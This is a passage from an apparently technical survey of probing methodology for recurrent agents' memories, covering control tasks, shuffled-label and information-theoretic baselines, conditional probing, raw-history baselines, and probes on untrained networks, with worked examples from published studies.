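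The opposite mistake is to choose a type that never recurs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked language models through training, but some test types were absent from the probe's training data. The control probe could not predict them and scored below zero, so subtracting its score gave a selectivity higher than the real score. Using whole episodes as types causes the same problem, because a proper split puts none of the training episodes in the test set. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, fixed one random answer for each test question. That control also measures memorisation only if the same question appears in both the training and test sets.

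The same study of language models shows that negative selectivity doesn't mean a variable is absent. Selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed below zero for two measures of sentence structure: how far apart two grammatically linked words are, and how deep a word sits in the sentence's structure. Both measures depend mostly on context, while the random labels depended on the word's identity, which a linear probe could read easily. An agent's memory could produce the same pattern if it encoded location clearly and a hidden variable only faintly.

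For a numerical target, the researcher can randomly shuffle the real values among the types, which keeps the distribution of values the same. If the target is a belief, the researcher should move each probability vector as a whole so that it still sums to 1. It is best to report R² on both the real and the shuffled values, since the control's R² can fall below zero and inflate the difference between them.

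For continuous locations, the control task assigns random labels to the cells of a grid, and the cell size matters. Neighbouring cells get unrelated labels, whereas most real features vary more smoothly. A probe may therefore fail the control because the labels change abruptly, yet still be able to memorise a smooth map. A random function that varies about as smoothly as the real feature may be a fairer control.

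### Shuffled labels and what they test

A simpler control assigns a random label to each sample separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks loosely enough to include this, as random labels on inputs that break any relationship with the target. This control tests much less than one that fixes a random label for each type. If every sample has its own random label, nothing the probe learns in training carries over to new samples, so a linear probe and an MLP with millions of parameters both score at chance on held-out data. Subtracting that score from the score on the real task removes the chance level but does not measure the probe's capacity.

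A researcher can often calculate the chance level without training a probe. *Chameleon* (2026), which probed a robot policy's memory for facts that the current camera image doesn't reveal, compared its scores with chance rates of 1/3 in a shell game and 1/27 in a seasoning task. Shuffling the labels is still useful for catching mistakes, because if a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance on the test set, something has leaked between the training and test sets.

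*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do something similar for numerical targets. They train a control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true physical state, then score it against the real targets on held-out episodes. They report each model's error as a percentage of the control's error. This was 0% to 7% for positions in most conditions and 3% to 22% for velocities. When they limited two of the simulators to a single video frame, which doesn't show velocity, the velocity error rose to about 130%.

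Expressing the probe's error as a percentage of the control's puts degrees and centimetres on a common scale. Because the control's targets are shuffled, it can do no better than predict a typical value, so an error of 100% means the probe is roughly as accurate as a constant guess. This percentage doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise from a given simulator's activations, because the control doesn't use them.

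Shuffling can be more informative when a probe might be able to produce a particular pattern from any activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a network that reads a whole sequence at once, on symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. The belief over the three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear regression from 64 activations to the belief reproduced this fractal. Because a projection from 64 dimensions to two has a lot of freedom to fit the beliefs, the researchers kept the same belief points but shuffled which sequence each belonged to. The regression then mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

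This rules out that the regression could have produced the fractal from any set of activations. The beliefs might still be easy to compute from the last few symbols, in which case the regression could recover the fractal from a network that only remembered those symbols. Shai and colleagues also fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and found that the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The regression's error fell during training, which is evidence that the network's architecture alone did not produce the result.

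Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, come closest to what a study of agents needs. They took a language model's activation at each point in its written reasoning, inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Across 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted this outcome from the activation with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for another (chance is 0.5). But earlier activations produced correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe could have scored well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was.

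They used two controls to test the effect of position in the text. The *origin control* gives every activation at a given position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, to measure how well the probe can memorise a label for each position. Its AUROC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate, to measure how much of the real score position alone can explain. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the first model and 0.53 for the second, so position explains little of the result.

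Both controls carry over to agents if the time step replaces the position in the text. In a T-Maze without random moves, an optimal agent's location always matches the step number, so shuffling locations among episodes at the same step leaves the labels unchanged and selectivity is exactly zero. This is the correct result, because tracking elapsed time alone would explain the probe's score. When the agent sometimes moves at random, the shuffled labels differ from the real ones, and any remaining selectivity comes from information about location beyond the elapsed time.

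### When control accuracy depends on the memory

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe itself could learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a problem with this. Their probe trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the language model's input, so that the model itself outputs the label. On the part-of-speech task it reached 94.3% accuracy with trained GPT-2, slightly more than an MLP probe. With a GPT-2 that had random weights it reached only 13.1%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.9%. This suggested that the new probe learned very little by itself. Yet its accuracy on the control task was 74.5%, the highest of the three probes tested, which made it look the least selective.

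To explain the contradiction, they ran the control task on the random model too:

| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for all three probes when the model changed, although the probes' capacity stayed the same. It therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can recognise a word from the activations.

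The same thing can happen with two agents that know the same facts. Suppose both remember the layout and their location among ten cells, but one encodes location as a single number and the other has a separate unit for each cell. A linear probe can read the layout perfectly from both. If the control task assigns each cell a random yes-or-no label, a linear probe can fit all 1,024 possible labellings from the ten units. From the single number it can fit only 20, because it can only divide the corridor at one point. The probe will look much more selective on the agent that uses a single number, although the probe's capacity and the agents' knowledge are the same in both cases.

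Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing probes on one memory than for comparing memories with one probe, though the second comparison can still be useful. When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers, a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain its small advantage in accuracy. They did not conclude that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

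Control accuracy is still useful if the researcher reports it with the real accuracy and doesn't rely only on the difference between them. If a probe predicts the hidden variable well but can't learn random labels assigned to locations from the same memory, its accuracy on the hidden variable probably doesn't come from a lookup table over locations. If it does well on both tasks, the researcher can try a smaller probe.

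A probe with a low control score can still do other kinds of inference. The linear probe that added up three noisy cues fails on 152 of the 256 random labellings of those cues, so it looks fairly selective, but it computed the belief itself from a memory that only stored the cues. Random labels can detect a probe that memorises arbitrary answers but not one that learns a simple rule, and the rules that connect observations to hidden variables are often simple.

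## Probing the raw observation history

The most direct way to test whether a probe can infer a hidden variable by a simple rule is to give the same kind of probe the agent's past observations and actions instead of its memory. How much this raw-history baseline can show depends on the definition of information. Researchers who probe language models disagreed about that definition in 2020 and 2021, and their arguments apply to agents with few changes.

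### The limit that the history sets

A recurrent network starts from a fixed memory vector and updates it with a fixed function, so the same history always produces the same memory. Anyone who has the history can calculate the memory by running the network, and learns nothing more about the environment from being handed the memory as well. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory:

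I(hidden variable; memory) ≤ I(hidden variable; history)

In the T-Maze with a reliable cue, the history has one bit of mutual information with the layout once the agent has seen the cue, so the memory contains at most one bit about it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this inequality to question what probing is for. They treated a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a label. A probe's average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label) can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, so

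I(label; representation) ≥ H(label) − loss

where H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. A better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. In terms of mutual information, they saw no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task.

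They then assumed that BERT, a widely used language model, never produces the same vectors for two different sentences. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would score equally well on both, and its score would measure a property of the language, not of BERT.

If a perfect probe predicts the T-Maze layout from an agent's memory with 80% accuracy, that is because the cue is right 80% of the time. The probe would do as well on any memory that keeps a trace of the cue, however faint or scrambled. Real memories can lose that trace because computers round numbers. A trace that halves at every step shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size after 50 steps, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a number that small when adding it to one of ordinary size. Mutual information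 can therefore show that a network has lost information about the layout, but not that it has inferred anything from its observations.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed *control functions*. A control function c takes the representation and strips out part of it. Theirs reduced a word's vector in context to the identity of the word, and then looked up a fixed vector for that word. The *gain* is the information lost in this step:

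gain = I(label; representation) − I(label; c(representation))

The gain is the information that a representation adds about the hidden variable beyond what c(representation) provides, where c is a function applied to the representation. For an agent, c could reduce the memory to the current observation, and the gain would then be what the memory adds from earlier in the episode. The gain can't be negative, because c only removes information. It can be negative when the baseline is instead the raw history, which may contain observations that the memory has lost.

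Pimentel and colleagues measured negative gains in practice when they trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT beat fastText, a set of context-free word vectors learned from text, in only five of them. The estimated gain ranged from −0.13 bits for Turkish to 0.27 bits for Korean. They attribute the negative values to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT's vectors further from its best possible fit than the probe on fastText's.

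The baseline's format also made a large difference. A second baseline used word vectors that started out random and were adjusted while the probe was trained. Like fastText, it gave the probe only the word's identity. Yet for Tamil, the language with the third-smallest training set, the remaining uncertainty was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with the second baseline. That gap is ten times the gap between fastText and BERT.

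A control function changes the probe's input, while a control task changes its labels. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared the two as ways of choosing a probe. They split the loss into three parts:

loss = H(label) − I(label; representation) + misfit

A probe's misfit is how far its probabilities are from the correct ones. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a well-fitted probe, defending a distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They also showed that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' control functions make nearly the same error if both methods use the loss instead of accuracy. In each case, the error is the probe's misfit on the real task minus its misfit on the control, up to a constant.

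Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't satisfy this, since each word keeps one label and a probe can often recognise the word. Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also give little reason to treat the methods as interchangeable. They scored more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, and the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.09 and 0.16 in English, French and Spanish (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking). They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single method, but those correlations are also weak, at 0.06 to 0.18.

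### Usable information

The main reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that training makes information easier to extract. They accepted this and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) did so using the theory of *usable information*, or V-information, that Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't account for the difficulty of decryption, but only the plain version is useful to a simple probe.

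Usable information depends on a family V of probes that the researcher chooses, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing an input R is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[Y] over all probes f in V

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

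If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any of the 51 cells of the T-Maze, its memory holds its position as a single number, and we want to predict whether it is in the middle 17 cells. The position determines the answer, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits. But a linear probe's predicted probability must rise, fall or stay constant along the whole corridor. Its best prediction is ⅓ in every cell, so the usable information is 0. If training adds a unit that is active only in the middle cells, the usable information becomes 0.918 bits, even though the network computed that unit from the position it already stored.

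The choice of V, the family of probes, is therefore a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable. An agent's memory can contain more information that these probes can use than its history does, and the difference measures how much easier the network has made the variable for them to decode.

Usable information assumes enough data to find the best probe in the family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed a measure that depends on the amount of data. It measures how much better a learner with some prior beliefs and N training examples predicts the label when it is also given the representation. Processing can increase this quantity, which approaches usable information as N grows. It can also be negative. With very little data, the learner overfitted to large vectors such as BERT's and predicted worse than it did without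 them. A long raw history has the same disadvantage, so it is worth comparing memory and history at several amounts of training data.

### Conditional probing

The usual way to compare a memory m with a baseline B is to train one probe on each and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues train two different probes. One receives the baseline joined to the memory, and the other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

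conditional score = score([B; m]) − score([B; 0])

The zeros only fill the space where the memory would be, so any constant would work, as would training the second probe on the baseline alone. If the score is the log-likelihood, the result estimates the usable information that the memory adds to the baseline, H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, m).

Subtracting the baseline's score and conditional probing give different results when the memory and the baseline contain different evidence about the answer. Suppose a T-Maze agent sees two cues, each correct with probability 0.8, and its memory keeps only the first. The baseline is the current observation, which is the second cue. Either cue alone gives an accuracy of 80% and a log-likelihood of −0.72 bits, so subtracting the scores gives zero and the memory seems to contribute nothing. A probe that receives both cues reaches −0.54 bits, so the conditional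 score is 0.18 bits. Its accuracy is still 80%, because the second cue can cancel the first but never outweigh it, so conditional probing scored by accuracy would miss the memory's contribution.

If the probes are perfectly fitted, the conditional score is at least as high as the difference between the separate scores, because the joint probe can ignore the baseline. It also can't be negative, because the joint probe can ignore the memory. If the memory has lost most of the history but contains one useful result computed from it, the difference is negative and the conditional score is positive.

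Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the small advantage of ELMo's first contextual layer over its second in Hewitt and Liang's study. The baseline was ELMo's context-free layer. Subtracting the baseline's score left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from information about the word itself, which the baseline already contained. Estimates this small are noisy. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional score was 0.17 bits and the plain difference was 0.18, but with perfectly fitted probes the conditional score could not be the lower of the two.

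With agents, the meaning of a positive conditional score depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the full history, the memory can't add any information, so a positive score means the network has put information from that history into a form the probe can use. If the baseline is a short window of recent observations, a positive score may only mean that the memory has kept an older observation.

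### Building the baseline for an agent

The baseline for the memory m_t should receive exactly what the network has received by step t: every observation up to o_t, every action up to a_{t−1}, and the reward or step number if the network gets them. Actions matter because they may determine the hidden variable, as they do for position in a corridor without random moves. Leaving them out makes the memory look better than it is. The baseline should exclude the current action a_t, because the agent chooses it using m_t, so it can reveal what the memory contains.

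The researcher then has to choose how far back the baseline goes. In the T-Maze with one reliable cue and a corridor of length 50, a baseline probe at the crossroads scores perfectly if its window includes the start of the episode and at chance if it doesn't. A ten-step window would therefore give the memory an apparent 50-percentage-point advantage that comes from keeping one observation. It is better to plot the baseline's score against the window length, from the current observation alone to the whole episode. The window length at which the baseline matches the memory shows how far back the evidence lies.

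Each step added to the window gives the probe more inputs, and a probe trained on too few episodes will overfit them. With four possible observations and four possible actions, each one-hot encoded, the full history at the crossroads takes 404 inputs (51 observations and 50 actions). In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) found the same trade-off for policies. They trained a network without memory to control a simulated humanoid robot from its most recent observations, each of which has 113 numbers. The average return was 77.9 with one observation and 99.1 with eight, but with sixteen it was lower than with eight and varied strongly between training runs.

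Running averages are a compact alternative to a long window:

e_t = λ · e_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · o_t

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the same formula applies to actions. After 50 steps, an observation keeps 0.5% of its initial weight if λ is 0.9 and 61% if λ is 0.99, so it makes sense to use several values. Three values give 24 inputs in the T-Maze instead of 404. Running averages lose most of the order of events but preserve counts approximately, and counts are enough to combine equally reliable cues or to track position from left and right moves. If they match the memory, the hidden variable requires little more than counting.

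The researcher should use the same probe family, episodes, time steps and data split for both probes, so that only their inputs differ. The researcher should tune each probe separately, because the best weight decay for 404 binary inputs is unlikely to be the best for 256 continuous activations, but both probes should get the same number of attempts. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. To remove differences in input size, the researcher can compress both inputs to the same length with a fixed random matrix. This may obscure the one input that matters, so the researcher should also report the uncompressed scores.

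Finally, it helps to train a sequence model, such as an LSTM, to predict the hidden variable from the full history. When the exact belief is too hard to calculate, the model's score estimates how much information the history contains about the variable. If a probe on the memory scores higher, the sequence model needs more training or more data, because by the data-processing inequality the memory can't contain more information about the variable than the history does.

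### Reading the result

The table assumes that the probes are linear and that the sequence model is well trained.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The memory clearly beats the full history | The network has made the variable easier to read, though an untrained network might do the same |
| The memory and the full history both score high | The variable is easy to read from the observations, and the memory may only store them |
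| The memory beats a short window but not the full history | The memory keeps older observations |
| The full history beats the memory, but the conditional score is positive | The memory has lost some evidence but makes other evidence easier to use |
| Both score low and the sequence model scores high | The history reveals the variable, but the memory doesn't encode it in a form that a linear probe can read |
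| All three score low | The history probably says little about the variable |

Many errors in building the baseline make the memory look better by comparison. The window may be too short, the actions may be missing, or the inputs may be so numerous or so awkwardly coded that the probe can't learn from them, as with the Tamil word vectors. If the baseline's score is still rising when the researcher adds the last episodes, it may overtake the memory with more data.

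A raw-history baseline can also be too strong. With enough data, a large multilayer probe or a recurrent decoder on the full history will match or beat any probe on the memory, whatever the agent has learned, so a lower score for the memory probe isn't evidence against the agent. A sequence model can show how much information about the hidden variable the history contains. Testing whether the network has made that information easier to decode requires the same kind of probe on both the history and the memory.

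### A plan in a visible world

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used an observation baseline to argue that an agent plans. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It saw the whole board, so nothing in the environment was hidden, and the probes instead predicted the agent's own future behaviour. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both sets also had a "never" class. The labels came from the rest of the episode.

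The agent had three recurrent layers that each updated three times per step. Each layer's memory was laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square. A linear probe received the numbers for either one square, which takes 160 weights, or the 3 × 3 patch around it. The baseline was the same kind of probe, given the current observation of the same square or patch, with seven numbers per square. It received no past observations or actions, and nothing from the rest of the board.

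Most squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's squares that the probe finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes. The table averages their results for each class from the agent's second layer.

| Target | Input area | Observation | Memory |
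|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 patch | 0.52 | 0.95 |

With one square, the baseline never predicted "up", "down" or "left", which is unsurprising because a single square contains almost no information about where a box will go. With a patch, the baseline's score doubled, while the score for the memory hardly changed. Bush and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square's position in the memory. The baseline's improvement also shows how little information it had. The agent's layers pass information between neighbouring squares at every update, so the memory at one position can reflect distant walls and targets that the baseline never received.

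The results therefore rule out decoding the plan from the immediate surroundings, but not from the whole board. A linear probe seems unlikely to decode it from the whole board, because finding a route around walls is hard to express as a weighted sum. Recent moves are a more plausible source, as with the foraging agent's future position, because a single observation of the board doesn't show which way the agent was moving. A baseline that gives the probe the whole board and the last few actions would test both possibilities.

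Another of their experiments separates computation from observation better than the baseline does. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its layers 15 updates while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions from the final layer improved over these updates. A raw-history baseline could not have improved, because the history gained only the number of steps. Part of the improvement may have come from the agent's memory settling into the range of values the probes were trained on. But the agent also solved more levels with this extra time, so it probably used the updates to work on its plan.

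Bush and colleagues also changed the plan directly. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' weight vectors to the agent's memory to steer it towards the long one. When they steered the agent's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors of similar size. When they steered the route of a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan than any decoding score, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the observation baseline.

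### Memories and value gradients

Leeftink and colleagues used a baseline that included information the agent could not observe. They theorize that a recurrent policy's memory should track the *co-state*, the gradient of the value function, which is how much the best achievable future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. They tested this on a simulated oscillator with two variables, a voltage v and a slower variable w. The agent observed only the voltage and had to bring both variables to zero.

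They calculated the optimal co-states numerically for 500 trajectories and trained six types of recurrent network on the task. Then they fitted a linear probe with weight decay to predict the co-state from the 64 numbers in each network's memory. The baseline was a linear fit from the true values of v and w, which reached an R² of 0.870 on the optimal trajectories. They recalculated this baseline for the states that each policy visited, so the differences in the table are not measured against exactly 0.870.

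| Network | R², trained on reward only | Difference from baseline | R², with extra co-state training | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

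A linear function of the state predicts the co-state as well as the GRU's memory does, so the GRU's R² of 0.87 is not good evidence that it learned the value gradient. Its memory may only track the state. Among the networks trained on reward alone, only S6 beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. The networks in the right-hand columns were also trained so that a linear map could predict an estimate of the value gradient from their memory. Their higher scores show that this extra training worked, but are only weak evidence about what agents learn without it.

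Leeftink and colleagues describe the baseline as the best a memory could do if it only tracked the state, but this is true only if the memory tracks the state linearly. The co-state is a function of the state and the time remaining, so a memory with 64 nonlinear units could beat the baseline by holding combinations of v, w and the elapsed time, without representing the value gradient. S6's advantage of 0.049 may have come from this. Testing a network with random weights on the same voltages and actions would help show whether it did.

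A raw-history baseline would test something else, namely how much of the score the agent's observations could explain without any computation by the network. The equations of the oscillator suggest that they could explain a good deal. They imply that

w = v − v³/3 + u − (rate of change of v)

where u is the agent's action. Two successive voltages and the action between them therefore nearly determine the hidden variable, and the cubic term is the only part that a linear probe can't calculate. That term is large at the start, when the voltage can be as high as 3, and negligible once the agent has brought the system close to zero. If the baseline left out the actions, it would confuse the agent's own pushes with changes in w.

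## Probing a network that was never trained

A recurrent network with random weights may still give the probe something close to the oscillator's cubic term, because its units combine past voltages and actions nonlinearly. Untrained networks often score surprisingly well, since they retain traces of past inputs and wide ones turn those traces into many nonlinear features. The untrained baseline measures how much of a score comes from these features rather than from training.

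### Fading memory

A simple recurrent network updates its memory with two weight matrices, W and U:

m_t = tanh(W m_{t−1} + U o_t)

When the activations are small, tanh barely changes them, and the memory is approximately a sum over the whole history:

m_t ≈ U o_t + W U o_{t−1} + W² U o_{t−2} + …

An observation from k steps ago is still present after k multiplications by W. If W shrinks vectors, the trace fades with every step but remains until numerical rounding removes it.

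Engineers have long used untrained recurrent networks. Jaeger (2001) developed the echo state network in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*. The input signal drives a large recurrent network with fixed random weights, called the *reservoir*, and training adjusts only a linear combination of the reservoir's responses (University of Groningen, *Echo State Networks and Reservoir Computing*). An untrained agent's memory with a linear probe on it is therefore an echo state network whose target is the hidden variable.

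The method requires the effect of the reservoir's initial state to fade over time. IEEE's *Echo state networks* defines this *echo state property* as the convergence of trajectories that start from two arbitrary memory vectors and receive the same inputs. Researchers usually scale W so that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Echo state networks* describes this as a working heuristic and not a guarantee.

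The reservoir can be something other than a neural network. Grezes (2025), in *Reservoir Computing*, describes an experiment in which researchers projected inputs into a bucket of water, recorded the waves and trained a pattern recogniser on the recordings. According to Lukoševičius and Jaeger, in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training*, random reservoirs outperformed classical, fully trained recurrent networks in many tasks, though the training methods for those networks were slow and unreliable.

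How well a reservoir does depends heavily on how fast its traces fade. Suppose the memory vectors for "up" and "down" in the T-Maze are a distance of 1 apart just after the cue, and this distance shrinks by the same factor at every step. Before fitting the probe, the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each unit. The best linear probe at the crossroads, 50 steps later, would then have these accuracies:

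| Factor per step | Distance at the crossroads | Accuracy on the layout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 60% |
| 0.92 | 0.015 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 100% |

A small change in the network's weights takes the baseline from nearly useless to nearly perfect. Without the noise, all five networks would score 100%, because an optimal agent that never moves at random produces only two memory vectors at the crossroads, and a probe with large enough weights can separate them. At a factor of 0.8, the probe's weights would have to be about 70,000 times larger than just after the cue, so even mild weight decay would prevent the probe from separating them.

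In an LSTM, the important setting is the forget gate's bias, which controls how much of each memory component survives a step. If the other weights are near zero, the surviving share is 50% with a bias of 0, 73% with a bias of 1 (a common choice) and 98% with a bias of 4. After 50 steps, the shares are about 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 40%. An untrained LSTM can therefore appear to remember the cue or to have lost it depending on this bias, which the researcher may never have checked.

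### Random features

When the activations are small, the memory is close to a linear function of the history, so a linear probe on it can't do much better than a linear probe on the full history. With larger weights, tanh makes the memory a nonlinear function of the history, and a variable can be easier to read from a random network's memory than from the raw history.

Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of enough *random features*, which are fixed random functions of the input, can approximate any sufficiently smooth quantity. The proof starts from the fact that such a quantity is a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn. A finite network holds a random sample of them, and a sample average approaches the full average as the sample grows, as in an opinion poll. This number of features is always enough:

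d = k K² R² / (ε δ)

Here k is the number of quantities, K is the largest value a feature can take, R measures how rough the quantities are as functions of the input, ε is the acceptable squared error, and δ is the chance that a random draw of features fails to achieve it. With two quantities, K = R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 400 features. Raising R to 10 gives 40,000. A hidden variable that flips whenever one observation changes is therefore much harder for a random network to encode than one that changes gradually.

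The formula gives a safe upper limit. In the simulation, the R² of a linear probe reached about 1 when the random network was about 100 units wide. But the simulation first passed its two numbers through 256 random cosine functions, which are themselves random features, so a probe on the network's input would probably have done as well. The simulation shows that a random network can pass the two numbers on in readable form, but not that it uncovers them.

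Kutluozen and colleagues also tested trained vision models, and the random networks did worse than these on most sets of images. The table gives the R² of linear probes that predict image features, such as positions, sizes and colours, from the vision model DINOv3, the same model with random weights, and the images themselves at 32 × 32 pixels.

| Images | Raw pixels | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
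| SVG-World (drawn scenes with people and animals) | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites (simple flat shapes) | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes (one object in a room) | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D (more realistic pictures of one object) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On SVG-World, the trained model scores 0.25 higher than the untrained one but lower than a probe on the pixels. A researcher who ran only the untrained baseline could conclude that training had taught the model to work out where things are, even though a weighted sum of pixels gives the positions almost exactly. The trained model beats both baselines only on MPI3D. The pixel probe did have the advantage of more inputs, 3,072 against the model's 768.

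All of this work concerns feedforward networks and vision models. The proposition assumes that the features are drawn independently, but the units of a recurrent network feed into one another. We therefore can't use results for a width of 100 to predict how a random recurrent agent with 100 units will score.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers studying recurrent networks met these problems decades before anyone probed agents. In the early 1990s, several groups trained networks to recognise formal languages, sorted the memory vectors into clusters, and interpreted the clusters as the states of a finite-state machine. In 1993, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* showed that this method could extract a finite-state machine from a network that didn't implement one. In one example, Kolen started a three-unit network with fixed weights from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. After 50 steps, the points had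 spread over the whole region that the network visits. An analyst who put the starting points in one cluster would see a single state with unpredictable successors, although the network was deterministic.

His other example was a dot on a spinning wheel. If an observer records only whether the dot is on the left or the right, the resulting sequences fit a context-free grammar. With three zones instead of two, they require a more complex, context-sensitive grammar. The wheel turns the same way in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from the observer's categories. A researcher makes a similar choice when picking labels for a probe.

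In 2004, Peter Tiňo and colleagues showed that recurrent networks with small random weights already group histories by their most recent symbols, because the influence of older inputs fades. If each step shrinks the distance between states to 0.3 of what it was, two histories that share their last three symbols end up in states at most 2.7% as far apart as they were before those symbols. The resulting clusters look like meaningful states even before training. They recommended also extracting a model from the untrained network and crediting training only with the improvement over that model.

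Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs trained on four tasks, including next-word prediction and translation, with LSTMs left at their random starting weights. An MLP probe predicted each word's part of speech or its *supertag*, one of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The lookup column gives the accuracy of always guessing each word's most common tag in the training text. The other columns show results for the first recurrent layer, and the trained network is a language model that read the text in both directions.

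| Target | Share of probe's training data | Lookup | Random LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe trains on all the data, the random network is only 3 points behind the trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the random network falls below the lookup table, while the trained network loses 2 points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the large training set let the probe recognise neighbouring words from the random network's memory and memorise which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to name the words a few positions away, and probes on the random LSTMs did better than probes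 on any trained one. The random network's high score thus came from the network retaining nearby words and the probe inferring the tag from them. An agent study can repeat the data-size comparison with little extra work by plotting the probe scores for the trained and untrained networks against the number of episodes the probe trains on.

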